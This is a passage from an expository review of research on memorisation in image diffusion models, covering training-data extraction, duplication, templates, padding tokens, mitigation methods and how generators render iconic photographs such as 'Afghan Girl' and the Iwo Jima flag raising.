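"Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models" compared the suspicious images with the training data and found 94 replicas within a distance of 0.15, or 109 when judged by eye. Even among the pictures most likely to be memorised, only about three captions in 10,000 produced a replica. Photographs of a recognisable person made up 58 per cent of the replicas, products for sale 17 per cent, and logos and posters 14 per cent. For example, the prompt "Ann Graham Lotz" produced a copy of the American evangelist's Wikipedia portrait at a distance of 0.031.

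Most of the reproduced pictures had at least 100 near duplicates. A hundred entries out of 160 million is one in 1.6 million, so a model can memorise a picture that makes up less than a millionth of its training data. The search started from heavily duplicated pictures and could hardly have found memorised pictures with few duplicates, so 100 is not a firm threshold. Iconic photographs still seem to make up a much smaller share of their dataset. By the earlier estimate, *A Man on the Moon* has about 87 of the 2.32 billion English entries in LAION-5B, or one in 27 million.

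The same search on Imagen, a larger image generator that Google had not released, covered only the 1,000 most duplicated pictures, and Imagen reproduced 23 of them. Nasr and colleagues conclude that Imagen memorises more than Stable Diffusion. The comparison is not quite fair, because the 1,000 most duplicated pictures are more likely to be memorised than the top 350,000 tested on Stable Diffusion.

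"Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models" tested whether models memorise unusual pictures. It measured how far each picture's CLIP embedding lay from its 1,000 nearest neighbours, then tried to extract the most isolated pictures. Imagen reproduced 3 of 500, each of which occurred only once in its training data, while Stable Diffusion reproduced none of 10,000. Repetition is therefore not strictly necessary for memorisation, at least in a model like Imagen, which was larger than Stable Diffusion and trained for longer on less data.

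### Why repetition matters

Training penalises the squared error of the network's estimate of the picture under the noise, so the guess with the smallest expected error is an average of the possible pictures. If a pixel has a brightness of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9 in three pictures with the same caption, and the noise hides which of the three is underneath, the best guess is 0.5. This is wrong for all three but has the lowest total penalty. For a caption like "a dog in the snow", which accompanies many different pictures, the best first estimate is therefore a blur. If a caption always accompanies the same picture, the average is that picture, so it is the network's best estimate even when the input is pure noise.

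As the noise gets lighter, some training pictures become more plausible than others. Gu, Du and colleagues (2023), in *On Memorization in Diffusion Models*, give the formula for the best possible estimate. It is a weighted average of all the training pictures, where each entry has the weight

exp(−d² / (2b²))

Here b is the strength of the noise, and d is the distance between the noisy image and that entry's picture, after that picture is dimmed as it would be in the noising process. If d² is 2b² for one picture and 4b² for another, their weights are 0.37 and 0.14, so the closer picture counts 2.7 times as much. But each entry is weighted separately, so if the more distant picture has 100 entries, their combined weight is 13.5, or 37 times that of the closer picture.

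The result then depends on how the software combines its estimates with and without the prompt, which Kim, Kim and Lee (2025) analyse mathematically in *How Diffusion Models Memorize*. At the first step, the estimate with the prompt is close to the memorised picture, and the estimate without it is close to the average of all training pictures. The software multiplies the difference between the two, by 7.5 in their experiments, and adds it to the estimate without the prompt. If a pixel has a brightness of 0.6 in the memorised picture and 0.5 in the average, the combined estimate is 0.5 + 7.5 × 0.1 = 1.25, which is brighter than white. The first step therefore exaggerates the differences between the memorised picture and the average.

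The partly cleaned image then becomes the input for both estimates at the next step. It already resembles the memorised picture, so the estimate made without the prompt also moves towards that picture. As the two estimates converge, the difference between them shrinks and the exaggeration fades. If both reach the memorised picture, the output matches it.

The proofs by Kim and colleagues assume a network that makes the best possible predictions, which no real network does. Kim and colleagues also tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 on 446 captions from a published list of memorised prompts, generating 20 images from each. For 135 captions, at least one image scored above 0.7 for similarity to the training picture on SSCD, the copy-detection measure described in the previous section. The first estimates for these captions were closer to the training picture than those for the other 311, and they stayed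 closer throughout, as the theory predicts.

Under Gu and colleagues' formula, a perfect denoiser could output only training pictures, whether or not they were repeated. Real networks can produce other pictures, probably because they are too small to memorise them all. Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 890 million weights, fewer than six for each of its 160 million training pictures. A single picture takes about 16,000 numbers, even in the compressed form the model uses.

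Repetition influences which pictures get more of this limited capacity. In the training run calculated earlier, a picture with one entry came up 6 times and a picture with 100 entries came up 640 times. Each time, training draws one noise level at random, usually out of a thousand, and corrects the network's estimate at that level. It therefore corrects the estimate for the single-entry picture at six noise levels at most, and between corrections 160 million other pictures change the weights in other ways. The corrections for the repeated picture cover hundreds of noise levels and come often enough to accumulate.

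### Why repetition is not enough

Webster and colleagues tested this on a small scale by generating nine images with Stable Diffusion from the caption of each of 100 of the most duplicated pictures in LAION-2B. Some outputs were exact replicas, and the headline about Sylvester Stallone mentioned earlier produced the same picture of him whatever the starting noise. Other outputs only loosely resembled the training picture, and the model did not reproduce some highly duplicated pictures at all. They suspected that the captions made the difference, because some pictures have many different captions and some captions are more distinctive than others.

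Controlled experiments support this suspicion. Gu and colleagues trained small diffusion models on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 tiny training pictures in ten categories. They counted an output as a replica if it was less than a third as far from the nearest training picture as from the second nearest. A model trained without labels produced no replicas among 10,000 outputs, but when they gave every picture its own label, more than 65 per cent of the outputs were replicas.

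In a related experiment, random labels that did not describe the pictures led to about as much memorisation as the true categories. Memorisation depends on how few pictures share a label. With 5,000 training pictures, replacing a single shared label with 1,000 random ones raised the share of replicas from about 10 per cent to over 90 per cent.

They saw a similar effect when they trained Stable Diffusion further on 400 pictures from ten categories. When every caption was "a picture", 22 per cent of the outputs were replicas, compared with 47 per cent when the captions also named the category.

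A title can work like a unique label. If 100 entries show Lange's photograph and all have the caption "Migrant Mother", that phrase occurs mostly with that one picture. Varied captions, such as "Great Depression lesson" and "famous women in history", link the photograph only weakly to their words, because those words also accompany many other pictures. "Afghan girl" is probably a weaker cue than "Migrant Mother" because it also describes thousands of other photographs.

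Model size also affects memorisation. Gu and colleagues measured the largest training set for which at least 90 per cent of a model's outputs were replicas. When they made the network two and a half times as wide, this size rose from about 1,000 pictures to about 5,000. The narrower network reached 90 per cent on 1,000 pictures only after ten times the usual amount of training. Adding layers increased memorisation only up to a point, after which it declined.

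Somepalli, Singla and colleagues, in *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, found the same dependence on the amount of data. Their models trained on 300 or 3,000 celebrity portraits plainly reproduced some of them, while a model trained on all 30,000 produced faces similar but not identical to the training pictures. A large, varied dataset therefore protects most pictures from being memorised. Repeated pictures lose much of this protection because their share of the training data shrinks more slowly as the dataset grows.

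### Whole pictures, templates and parts

A model can memorise a whole picture, a layout that many pictures share, or a single object. The definition by Nasr and colleagues uses pixel distance, which detects little besides whole pictures. Somepalli and colleagues used a broader definition, under which an output replicates content if it contains an object, in the foreground or background, that appears identically in a training picture, apart from small changes such as flipping or cropping.

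Somepalli and colleagues took 9,000 random captions from a set of 12 million attractive pictures that Stable Diffusion had trained on, generated one image from each, and searched the 12 million for the closest match. About 170 outputs, or 1.88 per cent, had an SSCD similarity above 0.5, and they saw significant copying in this group. The share is far higher than the three in 10,000 that Nasr and colleagues found, mainly because it includes partial replicas and uses a looser threshold. The 1.88 per cent figure is probably still too low, since the 12 million pictures were less than 0.6 per cent of the training data. The model also reproduced Munch's *The Scream*, which was in a larger part of the data that they had not searched.

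None of the outputs matched the picture whose caption was the prompt. Instead, phrases in the captions seem to have led the model to reproduce other pictures. When a prompt contained the words "Canvas Wall Art Print", about 20 per cent of the outputs showed one particular sofa, presumably from a photograph that a shop used to display its prints.

Repetition also played a part here. Pictures that closely matched an output averaged 34.1 duplicates, compared with 11.6 for a random picture from the same data. The difference is clear but modest, and it suggests that many pictures with more than 34 duplicates were never reproduced.

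The sofa was probably part of a template. Yarkoni, Sharif and Livni (2026), in *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts*, explain that print-on-demand shops produce such pictures with software that lays each new design over the same photograph of a T-shirt or a shower curtain. The dataset then contains many entries that are identical outside the printed area, and duplicate detection often misses them because the designs differ. The averaging argument applies to each part of the picture separately. The best estimate is exact outside the printed area, where the training pictures are identical, but inside it the pictures differ and the model has to rely on the prompt.

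Yarkoni and colleagues looked for memorised templates without access to the training data. They collected 108 product phrases, such as "unisex T-shirts", from the category lists of online shops, added words such as "floral" or "galaxy", and generated 11,400 images with Stable Diffusion 1.4. They found 67 templates from 43 of the phrases. The prompt "blue Unisex T-Shirt" produced the face of a real person. They found some matches by eye and traced others with an image search, so the count depends partly on their judgement, although they also checked it with a user study.

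A shop that sells the famous photograph *A Man on the Moon* as a canvas print may show it above the same sofa as hundreds of other prints. A model trained on these images could memorise the sofa and learn only a general impression of the astronaut.

### Memorising a picture and learning its subject

A model can also learn what a person looks like without memorising any single photograph. Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2025) call this imitation, and in *How Many Images Does It Take?* (earlier titled *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*) they estimate how many training pictures it requires. The most direct method, training many models with different numbers of pictures of the same person, would cost millions of dollars, so they compared people who already had different numbers of pictures in the training data.

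In one study, researchers chose 400 celebrities, 400 politicians and two sets of 400 artists. They searched the captions for each name and used face recognition to check that the person was in the picture, which was true only about 60 per cent of the time. For artists, they checked the style in a similar way. They generated 1,000 images for each name and measured how closely the faces or styles resembled the training pictures. Then they sorted the names by number of training pictures and looked for the point where the similarity jumped.

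| Model | Celebrities | Politicians | Classical artists | Modern artists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent diffusion model trained on LAION-400M | 626 | 449 | 416 | 412 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 | 399 | 284 | 304 | 208 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 371 | 302 | 302 | 212 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 617 | 385 | 330 | 292 |

Verma and colleagues found that image models' ability to imitate a subject jumped once the training data held between about 200 and 630 pictures of it. To check the method, they also trained models on new names with controlled numbers of pictures, and the thresholds differed by up to 10 per cent. Each threshold describes a whole group, such as celebrities, and may not hold for a particular person.

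These thresholds are numbers of pictures of a person, whereas the 100 near duplicates in the extraction experiment are copies of one picture. A model trained on a few hundred different photographs of Che Guevara could learn his face from several angles without memorising any of them. If the photographs were instead near-identical files of *Guerrillero heroico*, the model could memorise Korda's portrait without learning what Guevara looked like from the side. The imitation study assumes that every picture of a person contributes equally. Verma and colleagues found that this held for their data, but it is less plausible for someone whom the public knows mainly from one photograph.

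### Repeated tokens in Stable Diffusion

Stable Diffusion's way of processing prompts seems to make memorisation worse. CLIP's text network splits a prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and places a marker at the end. Version 1.4 always uses 77 positions and fills the empty ones by repeating the end marker. Each position carries information from everything before it, and CLIP is trained to represent the whole prompt only at the end marker, so the repeated markers all contain nearly the same summary. The memorised prompts that researchers had previously reported were all shorter than 40 tokens, so each came with more than 30 repetitions of its summary.

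Kim and No (2026), in *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings*, tested how much these repetitions matter. They collected 458 prompts that reliably reproduce a training picture, blanked out parts of each embedded prompt, and measured the SSCD similarity between the new and original outputs. Blanking the end marker itself hardly changed the output, with a similarity of 0.95. Blanking the words of the prompt lowered the similarity to 0.42, which still preserved much of the picture. Blanking the repeated markers but keeping the words lowered it to 0.07.

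They use this result to explain why version 2.1, which fills the empty positions with a neutral token, reproduces whole training pictures much less often. Its developers had also deduplicated the training data, which is the more common explanation. The two versions also use different text encoders, so comparing them cannot show which change mattered.

The evidence that padding plays a role in memorisation comes from altering a model after training. Stable Diffusion 1.4 was trained with repeated padding markers, so removing them afterwards takes away a cue that the link between caption and picture depends on. This is good evidence about how the model retrieves a memorised picture, but weaker evidence that different padding during training would have prevented memorisation.

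Memorisation also happens without this kind of padding. Imagen, which uses a different text encoder, T5, reproduced 23 of 1,000 pictures, and the CIFAR-10 models that reproduced their training pictures used no text. The best evidence that deduplication reduces memorisation is still OpenAI's before-and-after test of DALL·E 2, described earlier.

Templates fit both explanations. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (Zhao, Triantafillou and Triantafillou, 2026) found that Stable Diffusion 2.0 still reproduces them, as one would expect if deduplication had removed near-identical files but left the shop pictures. The paper also measured attention, which is how heavily the network draws on each token while it removes noise. When version 1.4 reproduced a whole picture, the end marker received far more attention than it did for ordinary prompts, but when version 2.0 reproduced a template, attention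 concentrated on other tokens instead.

Deduplication probably explains most of the decline in whole-picture replicas, and the change in padding may well have contributed. Training the same model twice on the same data with different padding would separate the two effects. Kim and No did not do this, and it would be expensive.

### Preventing replicas

Developers can deduplicate the data or vary the captions before training. Most recent research instead aims to stop a trained model from reproducing what it has memorised. Kim and No replaced the repeated end markers with exclamation marks, which lowered the similarity to the original output to 0.14. Blanking the remaining end marker as well lowered it to 0.08. For 1,500 ordinary prompts, the match between prompt and picture barely changed, from 0.35 to 0.34.

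Zhao and colleagues compared several methods, tuning each one's settings, on prompts whose outputs had an SSCD similarity above 0.7 to the training picture. Their own method steers each step away from the estimate that the memorised prompt would produce and towards one made with less attention to the suspicious tokens. The table gives the average similarity to the training picture, where lower is better.

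| Method | Whole pictures, version 1.4 | Templates, version 1.4 | Templates, version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.875 | 0.776 | 0.735 |
| Adding random tokens to the prompt | 0.328 | 0.617 | 0.543 |
| Weakening the prompt's influence | 0.115 | 0.545 | 0.260 |
| Moving attention away from the end marker | 0.113 | 0.602 | 0.356 |
| Adjusting the starting noise | 0.191 | 0.479 | 0.401 |
| Zhao and colleagues' method | 0.079 | 0.517 | 0.193 |

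Whole pictures are much easier to suppress than templates. The best result for templates in version 1.4, an average similarity of 0.479 from adjusting the starting noise, is only just below the 0.5 threshold that Somepalli and colleagues used for copying. The results also depend on the set-up. Kim and No weakened the prompt's influence and got a similarity of 0.51, much worse than the 0.115 in the table, but they used different prompts and compared the outputs with the model's original output instead of the training picture.

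Suppressing a memorised picture can also make the model follow the prompt less closely. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, the CLIP similarity between prompt and output fell from 0.346 to 0.266 for whole pictures. Part of that drop is unavoidable because the training picture often suits its own caption well. In *Rethinking Memorization Mitigation in Diffusion Models*, Joo, Kim and colleagues (2026) try to reduce the loss by spreading attention over neighbouring tokens and then strengthening the words of the prompt. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, their outputs matched the prompts slightly better than those of a competing method (0.273 compared with 0.265) at the same similarity to the training pictures (0.2265). The same settings also reduced template replicas in DeepFloyd IF, a generator that uses T5.

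None of these methods removes the picture from the model's weights. A company that runs its generator on its own servers can apply them to every request, but Stable Diffusion's weights are public, so anyone can run the model without these methods and generate the replicas again.

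## How image generators render iconic photographs

The searches for replicas started from the most duplicated pictures in the training data, so they show little about what a generator does when someone asks it for *Tank Man*. Two studies asked generators for famous pictures directly. Van Noord and Garcia prompted two versions of Stable Diffusion for the 26 photographs on Van der Hoeven's list. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic prompted five generators for 767 famous works, most of them paintings, album covers, films and television series. In both studies, a picture's fame did not reliably predict whether a generator would produce it correctly.

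### Three prompts for each photograph

Van Noord and Garcia wrote three prompts for each of the 26 photographs: its title, the title after the words "A photograph of", and a description of the scene. The description for *Tank Man* was "a man stood in front of a column of tanks leaving Tiananmen Square". They generated 50 pictures from each prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and another 50 with version 3.5, for a total of 7,800 pictures.

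Some prompts contain much more information than others. The one for *Guerrillero heroico* names Che Guevara, while the one for *Migrant Mother* is "destitute mother with her children", with no date or place. Differences between the results for two photographs may therefore be partly due to their prompts.

### Tracing an output back to the original

The surest way to find out whether *Afghan Girl* influenced an output would be to retrain the model without the photograph and compare the results, but this is far too expensive. Van Noord and Garcia instead used a detector that other researchers had trained on generated variants of known pictures to identify the original behind each variant.

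They gave the detector a database of a million pictures plus the 26 photographs. For each output of version 3.5, the detector scored every picture in the database from 0 to 100, the estimated probability that the picture had influenced the output. They averaged each photograph's scores over the 50 outputs from a prompt and counted the photograph as influential if its average was at least 1.

The detector linked the outputs to the right photograph for 8 of the 26 titles and 18 of the 26 descriptions. Adding "A photograph of" to the titles left their count at 8. Seven photographs did not reach the threshold with any prompt, including *Saigon Execution*, *The Founding of the PRC* and the picture of Alan Kurdi. Most of the other scores were low, and only *Raising the Flag on Iwo Jima* and *Guerrillero heroico* scored above 50.

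These scores are weaker evidence of influence than they may seem. When the prompt was the title *The Vulture and the Little Girl*, the detector found no link to Kevin Carter's photograph. When the prompt was a description, the score was 20.9, although the outputs did not match the original in composition or style. The detector seems to respond mainly to what a picture shows, and a model prompted for a starving child and a vulture will produce them whether or not it trained on Carter's photograph. Some of the rise from 8 to 18 probably comes from the prompts themselves.

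The database is also tiny compared with the training data. The model may have learned what the Hindenburg looked like from newsreel frames and other photographers' pictures. Most of those are missing from the database, so the detector may attribute their influence to Sam Shere's famous photograph. It is also uncertain whether Stable Diffusion 3.5 was trained on the 26 photographs. They are in LAION-5B, but De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic note that the developers of Stable Diffusion XL and 3 have not disclosed their training data, and the same seems to be true of 3.5.

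### Circulation and attribution

If repetition on the web determined influence, the most widely copied photographs would score highest. The table lists the number of web copies Smits and Ros found for each photograph and its highest score across the three prompts.

| Photograph | Web copies | Highest score | Prompt that gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Man on the Moon* | 186,921 | 12.6 | description |
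| *Guerrillero heroico* | 108,288 | 69.4 | description |
| *Raising a Flag over the Reichstag* | 90,344 | 6.4 | description |
| *Raising the Flag on Iwo Jima* | 63,249 | 60.0 | "A photograph of" and title |
| *Tank Man* | 63,182 | 3.0 | description |
| *Afghan Girl* | 47,892 | 14.6 | "A photograph of" and title |
| *Accidental Napalm* | 38,619 | 2.0 | "A photograph of" and title |
| *The Founding of the PRC* | 2,865 | below 1 | none |

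The number of copies may matter somewhat, since the photograph with the fewest has no score. But the Iwo Jima photograph and *Tank Man* differ by only 67 copies, and one scored twenty times as high as the other. The Reichstag photograph has 27,000 more copies than the Iwo Jima one but about a tenth of its score.

The titles may explain part of this. "Iwo Jima" rarely appears in a caption unrelated to the battle, whereas "tank" and "man" appear in all kinds of captions. However, "Raising a flag over the Reichstag" is about as specific as "Raising the flag on Iwo Jima", and the detector did not match the outputs for that title to the photograph. Another possible reason, which no one has tested, is that Joe Rosenthal's picture survives deduplication better. The Marine Corps War Memorial near Washington repeats its pose in bronze, and photographs of the memorial differ enough from one another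 to remain in a dataset after near-identical files are removed.

Van Noord and Garcia attribute the weak influence of most photographs to the way developers process data and train models. They cannot say which step is responsible, because finding out would require training several versions of the same model.

### Similarity to the original

For the second measure, Van Noord and Garcia averaged the cosine similarity between the CLIP embedding of the original photograph and those of the 50 outputs from a prompt. For version 3.5, the average was 0.65 for titles and 0.74 for descriptions. The top 50 Google image results for the same titles averaged 0.76, since many of those results showed the photograph itself.

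They also compared the 50 outputs with each other. Those from titles had an average similarity of 0.85, well above their similarity to the original. Stable Diffusion 3.5 thus produces fairly similar images each time it is given the same title, and in many cases those images are wrong. The similarity among Google's results was only 0.71, because they also included related photographs, book covers and portraits of the photographer.

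Version 1.4, which has much poorer picture quality, scored almost the same as version 3.5 for similarity to the originals. CLIP similarity depends mostly on a picture's content, so a crude picture of an astronaut on the moon can score as high as a sharp one. The score therefore cannot show whether an output is a replica.

### What viewers recognised

Van Noord and Garcia showed each of eight volunteers 52 pictures from version 3.5, one made from the title of each photograph and one from its description. They asked the volunteers whether they knew the image that each picture was based on. The volunteers said yes for 13 per cent of the pictures made from titles and 26 per cent of those made from descriptions. In four of these cases, the volunteer then described the wrong image.

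The volunteers were better at identifying the historical event. Given five events to choose from, they picked the right one for 47 per cent of the title pictures and 65 per cent of the description pictures, compared with the 20 per cent expected from guessing. An output can evidently suggest the right war or disaster without suggesting the specific photograph.

The astronaut was the easiest to recognise, with 86 per cent of people recognising it when the prompt was the title and 71 per cent when it was a description. Nobody recognised the kiss in Times Square when the prompt was its title, "V-J Day in Times Square", but 83 per cent did when the prompt described a sailor kissing a woman. Six photographs, including *Migrant Mother* and the Reichstag flag, were not recognised with either prompt.

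Eight volunteers, all between 25 and 30 years old, are too few for firm conclusions about single photographs. The percentages look like sixths and sevenths, so one volunteer's answer moved a result by 14 points or more. The study also does not report whether the volunteers knew the originals. In the large survey described at the start, most people recognised only four of 25 famous historical photographs, so some volunteers may never have seen the picture of Salvador Allende's last day and would not have recognised even a perfect replica. Showing them the originals afterwards and asking the same question would have shown whether the generated images were poor replicas or the originals were unfamiliar.

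### Why the prompts fail

Viewers of Lange's photograph saw its subject, Florence Owens Thompson, as a poor white woman, but Stable Diffusion consistently drew people with darker skin when the prompt contained "migrant". The word accompanies many recent news pictures, and the model evidently learned more from those than from the few entries in which "migrant" and "mother" together refer to the 1936 portrait. The description avoids the word but also omits everything that would place the scene in the Depression, and no volunteer chose the right historical context for either picture.

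"Afghan girl" worked better than "Migrant Mother", even though "Migrant Mother" usually refers to one photograph and "Afghan girl" could describe thousands. "Afghan girl" scored 14.2 on attribution, and half of the volunteers who saw the output recognised it. A title seems to work best when its words literally describe something like the photograph. McCurry's photograph is roughly a portrait of a girl from Afghanistan, but Lange's doesn't match what a model learns "migrant mother" means from today's captions.

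Other failures fit this explanation:

- Prompts with "tank" or "soldier" mostly produced pictures in the style of cartoons or video games.
- The title *Guerrillero heroico* did not produce Che Guevara, but his name in the description did, and the share of volunteers who chose the right historical context rose from 0 to 100 per cent.
- The description of *Afghan Girl* speaks of a "refugee" without giving a sex, and the model changed the subject's gender. When a prompt does not mention gender, the model tends to draw men.
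- For *Accidental Napalm*, a soldier took the place of the girl.

Even the better outputs contain errors that matter in a historical photograph. In side-by-side comparisons, the volunteers found the pictures for *Afghan Girl* close to the original, but the girl lacked the green eyes for which the portrait is famous. The burning monk appeared in colour, with flames around him instead of on him, and without the crowd that watches in Malcolm Browne's photograph. For Lee Miller's picture of Holocaust survivors, the model generated elderly people in modern coats.

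### Recognition and reuse in five generators

Van Noord and Garcia's measures do not distinguish well between an output that reproduces a photograph and one that shows the same scene in a new way. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic designed their scores to make this distinction. They took 767 titles from Wikidata, the database behind Wikipedia, keeping only works with articles in more than 20 languages. Of these, 374 have a single canonical picture and 393 are films, series and animations. Each generator made ten pictures per title, using only the title as the prompt.

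The recognition score is the share of the ten pictures whose CLIP similarity to the canonical picture is above 0.7. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic chose this threshold after finding that pictures of the same work had an average similarity of 0.85 and pictures of different works 0.47. The visual reuse score is the average share of reused tiles in the recognised pictures only. Software cuts each of these pictures into 16 tiles and compares every tile with the tiles of the canonical picture, regardless of position. A tile counts as reused if the similarity is above 0.6 on DINOv3, a network that is good at matching visual details.

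The combined score is

recognition × (1 − reuse)

Suppose a generator makes ten pictures for *The Scream*. Eight are recognisable, and on average four of their 16 tiles match the painting. Recognition is 0.8, reuse is 0.25, and the combined score is 0.8 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.6. The score would be 0 if all ten pictures were perfect replicas, or if none were recognisable.

For works with a single canonical picture, the averages were as follows:

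| Generator | Recognition | Visual reuse | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen 4 | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.45 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Flux Schnell | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Google's Imagen 4 recognised the most works and reused the most of them, while Flux Schnell, a fast generator from Black Forest Labs, recognised the fewest and reused the least. The recognition and reuse scores had a correlation of 0.58 for these works and 0.40 for films, series and animations, so a generator that evokes a work more reliably also tends to reproduce more of it. Imagen 4 and Stable Diffusion 3 get the same combined score for different reasons, so it is useful to read the two components separately. Only 12 to 27 per cent of recognised works, depending on the generator and the type of work, had a combined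 score above 0.8.

One example is an actual photograph, *Pillars of Creation*, the Hubble telescope's picture of columns of gas and dust. Given those three words as a prompt, Imagen 4 made ten recognisable pictures, all close replicas. Its combined score was 0, which means that practically every tile matched the original. Stable Diffusion 3 also made ten recognisable pictures, but they were new versions of the image and scored 0.73. None of Flux Schnell's pictures were recognisable.

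De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic checked the scores against people's judgements. Three hundred online workers rated 1,000 pairs of pictures, and the recognition score agreed with the majority in 91 per cent of cases. The reuse score correlated with their ratings at 0.71 overall, but at only 0.35 in the middle range, where a picture reproduces some parts and changes others. Generated versions of famous photographs may often fall in that range.

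### What makes a work recognisable

For Stable Diffusion 2.1, De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic compared recognition with several properties of each work. Recognition correlated more strongly with the distinctiveness of the title (0.50) than with the number of related pictures. They measured distinctiveness by how far a title's embedding lies from those of the most similar captions. "Wish You Were Here" appears very often in LAION-400M, mostly without any connection to the Pink Floyd album, and the generator almost never produced anything like the cover.

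The strongest correlation was with the year of creation, at −0.63, so older works tended to do better. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic suggest that this is because people have reproduced canonical artworks online more often. The mix of works could also explain it, since the older ones are paintings, whose titles often describe what they show, while many of the newer ones are album covers with titles such as *Physical Graffiti*. Among photographs alone, van Noord and Garcia found no relation between the year of a photograph and how often the volunteers recognised it.

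Visually memorable works also did somewhat better (0.32), but this pattern doesn't transfer well to the 26 photographs either. When Saleh and van Noord ranked them by predicted memorability, *Migrant Mother* came third and *Raising the Flag on Iwo Jima* twentieth.

Image generators are less likely to produce a recognisable version of a famous picture when the prompt rewords its title. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic replaced one word of each title with a synonym, such as "The Shriek" for "The Scream". Among works with a single picture, Imagen 4 had produced recognisable versions of 233 from their original titles, and it did so for 73 of these (31 per cent) with the synonym. Stable Diffusion 3 did so for 23 of 200. When a literal description replaced the title, the figures were 35 per cent for Imagen 4 and 13 per cent for Stable Diffusion 3.

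That seems to contradict van Noord and Garcia, who got better results from descriptions than from titles. But their descriptions named people, places and wars, whereas De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic instructed the software that wrote theirs to leave out all identifying details. Together, the results suggest that generators rely mostly on proper names in the prompt. The percentages also exclude any works that a generator could produce only from a description, which makes descriptions look less effective than they are.

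These findings may not hold for photographs. About 25 of the 767 works (3.3 per cent) are news photographs, and De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic do not report separate results for them. They also removed titles that contain names, to test the connection between ordinary words and pictures. That rule would presumably exclude *Raising the Flag on Iwo Jima*, the photograph that Stable Diffusion 3.5 reproduced most consistently from its title.

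### *Afghan Girl* and Midjourney

Midjourney is a popular commercial image generator whose developer keeps the weights private. Online discussions of AI and copyright bring up a Midjourney picture of an Afghan girl that looks very much like McCurry's portrait. Nobody seems to have published a test that records the version, prompt and number of attempts, so it is unclear whether Midjourney made such pictures every time or once in several hundred tries. McCurry's photograph has 47,892 copies in circulation on the web, so the training data probably contained many entries for it, which made up a large share of the captions with "Afghan girl". This is much more likely than the explanation some people give, that the data contained a single photograph with that caption.

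For PetaPixel's *I Recreated the Most Iconic Photos of All Time With AI* (2024), the photographer Matt Growcoot used long prompts to try to re-create *Afghan Girl*, the Iwo Jima flag raising and other famous photographs in Midjourney and OpenAI's DALL-E. His prompt for *Afghan Girl* specified the year, film brand, head-and-shoulders framing, loose red scarf and green eyes. Midjourney's version was far more realistic than DALL-E's. Notebookcheck, a technology news site, concluded that re-creating the photographs had not been particularly difficult.

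Most of the resemblance to *Afghan Girl* comes from the prompt. A portrait photographer given the same instructions and a suitable model would also produce something like McCurry's picture. The Iwo Jima result is more telling, because DALL-E arranged the marines almost as they appear in Rosenthal's photograph, and the positions of six struggling bodies are hard to describe.

The clearest near-replicas from Midjourney are of film stills. In *an artist fights back and midjourney*, Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, describes how the artist Southen got the then-latest version to produce a picture that closely matches a famous still from the film *Joker*. Marcus infers that the company trained on high-resolution copyrighted images. Publicity stills spread in much the same way as iconic photographs, with hundreds of sites publishing the same file with similar captions.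 The *Joker* example therefore makes it plausible that Midjourney also memorised some famous photographs, though it is not evidence about *Afghan Girl* in particular.

### Newer generators

Midjourney released version 8.2 in July 2026, several versions after the one that produced the *Joker* picture. No published study seems to have tested the 26 photographs on it or on any other generator from 2026. The newest model in the two studies above is Imagen 4, from 2025.

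Zhao and colleagues (2026) provide some indirect evidence. They tested Stable Diffusion 2.0 only for template replicas, because whole-picture replicas are much rarer in newer models trained on deduplicated data. They also found that, in this version, many prompts from published lists of memorised examples no longer produce anything close to the training picture.

*Beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) checks generated artworks for replicas of training pictures. It flags an output that is more similar to a training picture than 99 per cent of independent human artworks are to each other. By chance, this rule should flag about 25 pictures per model, which implies a sample of around 2,500 per model. It flagged far fewer, and the paper attributes all of them to coincidences of style.

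An audit that finds no replicas in 2,500 outputs is reassuring about ordinary use, but it has little bearing on famous photographs. Among the most duplicated pictures in Stable Diffusion 1.4's training data, about three captions in 10,000 led to a replica. At that rate, 2,500 outputs would contain fewer than one replica on average. A model could reproduce *Pillars of Creation* every time someone typed its title and still pass if that title was not among the audit's prompts. Testing the 26 photographs on current generators would take only 3,900 images per model, with 50 images for each of three prompts per photograph.

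### Memorisation or knowledge

If someone types "Raising the Flag on Iwo Jima" and the generator returns six marines in the exact arrangement of Rosenthal's photograph, the result can count as both memorisation and knowledge. It nearly matches a training picture, but the title refers to that photograph, so any other arrangement would be wrong.

One argument for treating these reproductions as knowledge is that some users want them. The titles of the 767 works appear in about 6 per cent of the prompts in DiffusionDB, a large public collection of prompts by users of Stable Diffusion, though some of those users probably meant an ordinary kiss rather than Klimt's painting. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic argue that users who name a work expect the generator to reproduce at least its salient features. A person drawing the flag-raising from memory would also try to get the diagonal pole and the straining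 bodies right, and everyone would take that as a sign that they knew the picture. Memorisation is also less of a privacy worry here, because a photograph that has appeared on tens of thousands of web pages is already public.

The argument for calling this memorisation is that a model learns to output a famous photograph the same way it learned the portrait of Ann Graham Lotz, from many entries that pair the same picture with similar words. Fame also doesn't end McCurry's copyright in *Afghan Girl*. *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem* proposes the term "plagiaristic outputs" for near-verbatim outputs, since people would call them plagiarism if a human had made them. The synonym test is also evidence against the word "knowledge". Most people who know *The Scream* could work out what "The Shriek" refers to, but generators no longer reproduced most works when one word changed, which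 looks more like retrieving a picture by its label than knowing it.

Most renderings of iconic photographs fall between these cases. *The Files are in the Computer* (2024), a study of memorisation and copyright, discusses generated pictures of Darth Vader in a bicycle accident in Telford, England. No such scene exists in *Star Wars*, so the pictures cannot be copies of a training image, and researchers would not count them as memorised. Yet the helmet may be a near-exact copy of one in the training data. Measures that compare whole pictures miss this kind of reuse, but a tile-by-tile score such as De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic's can detect some of it.

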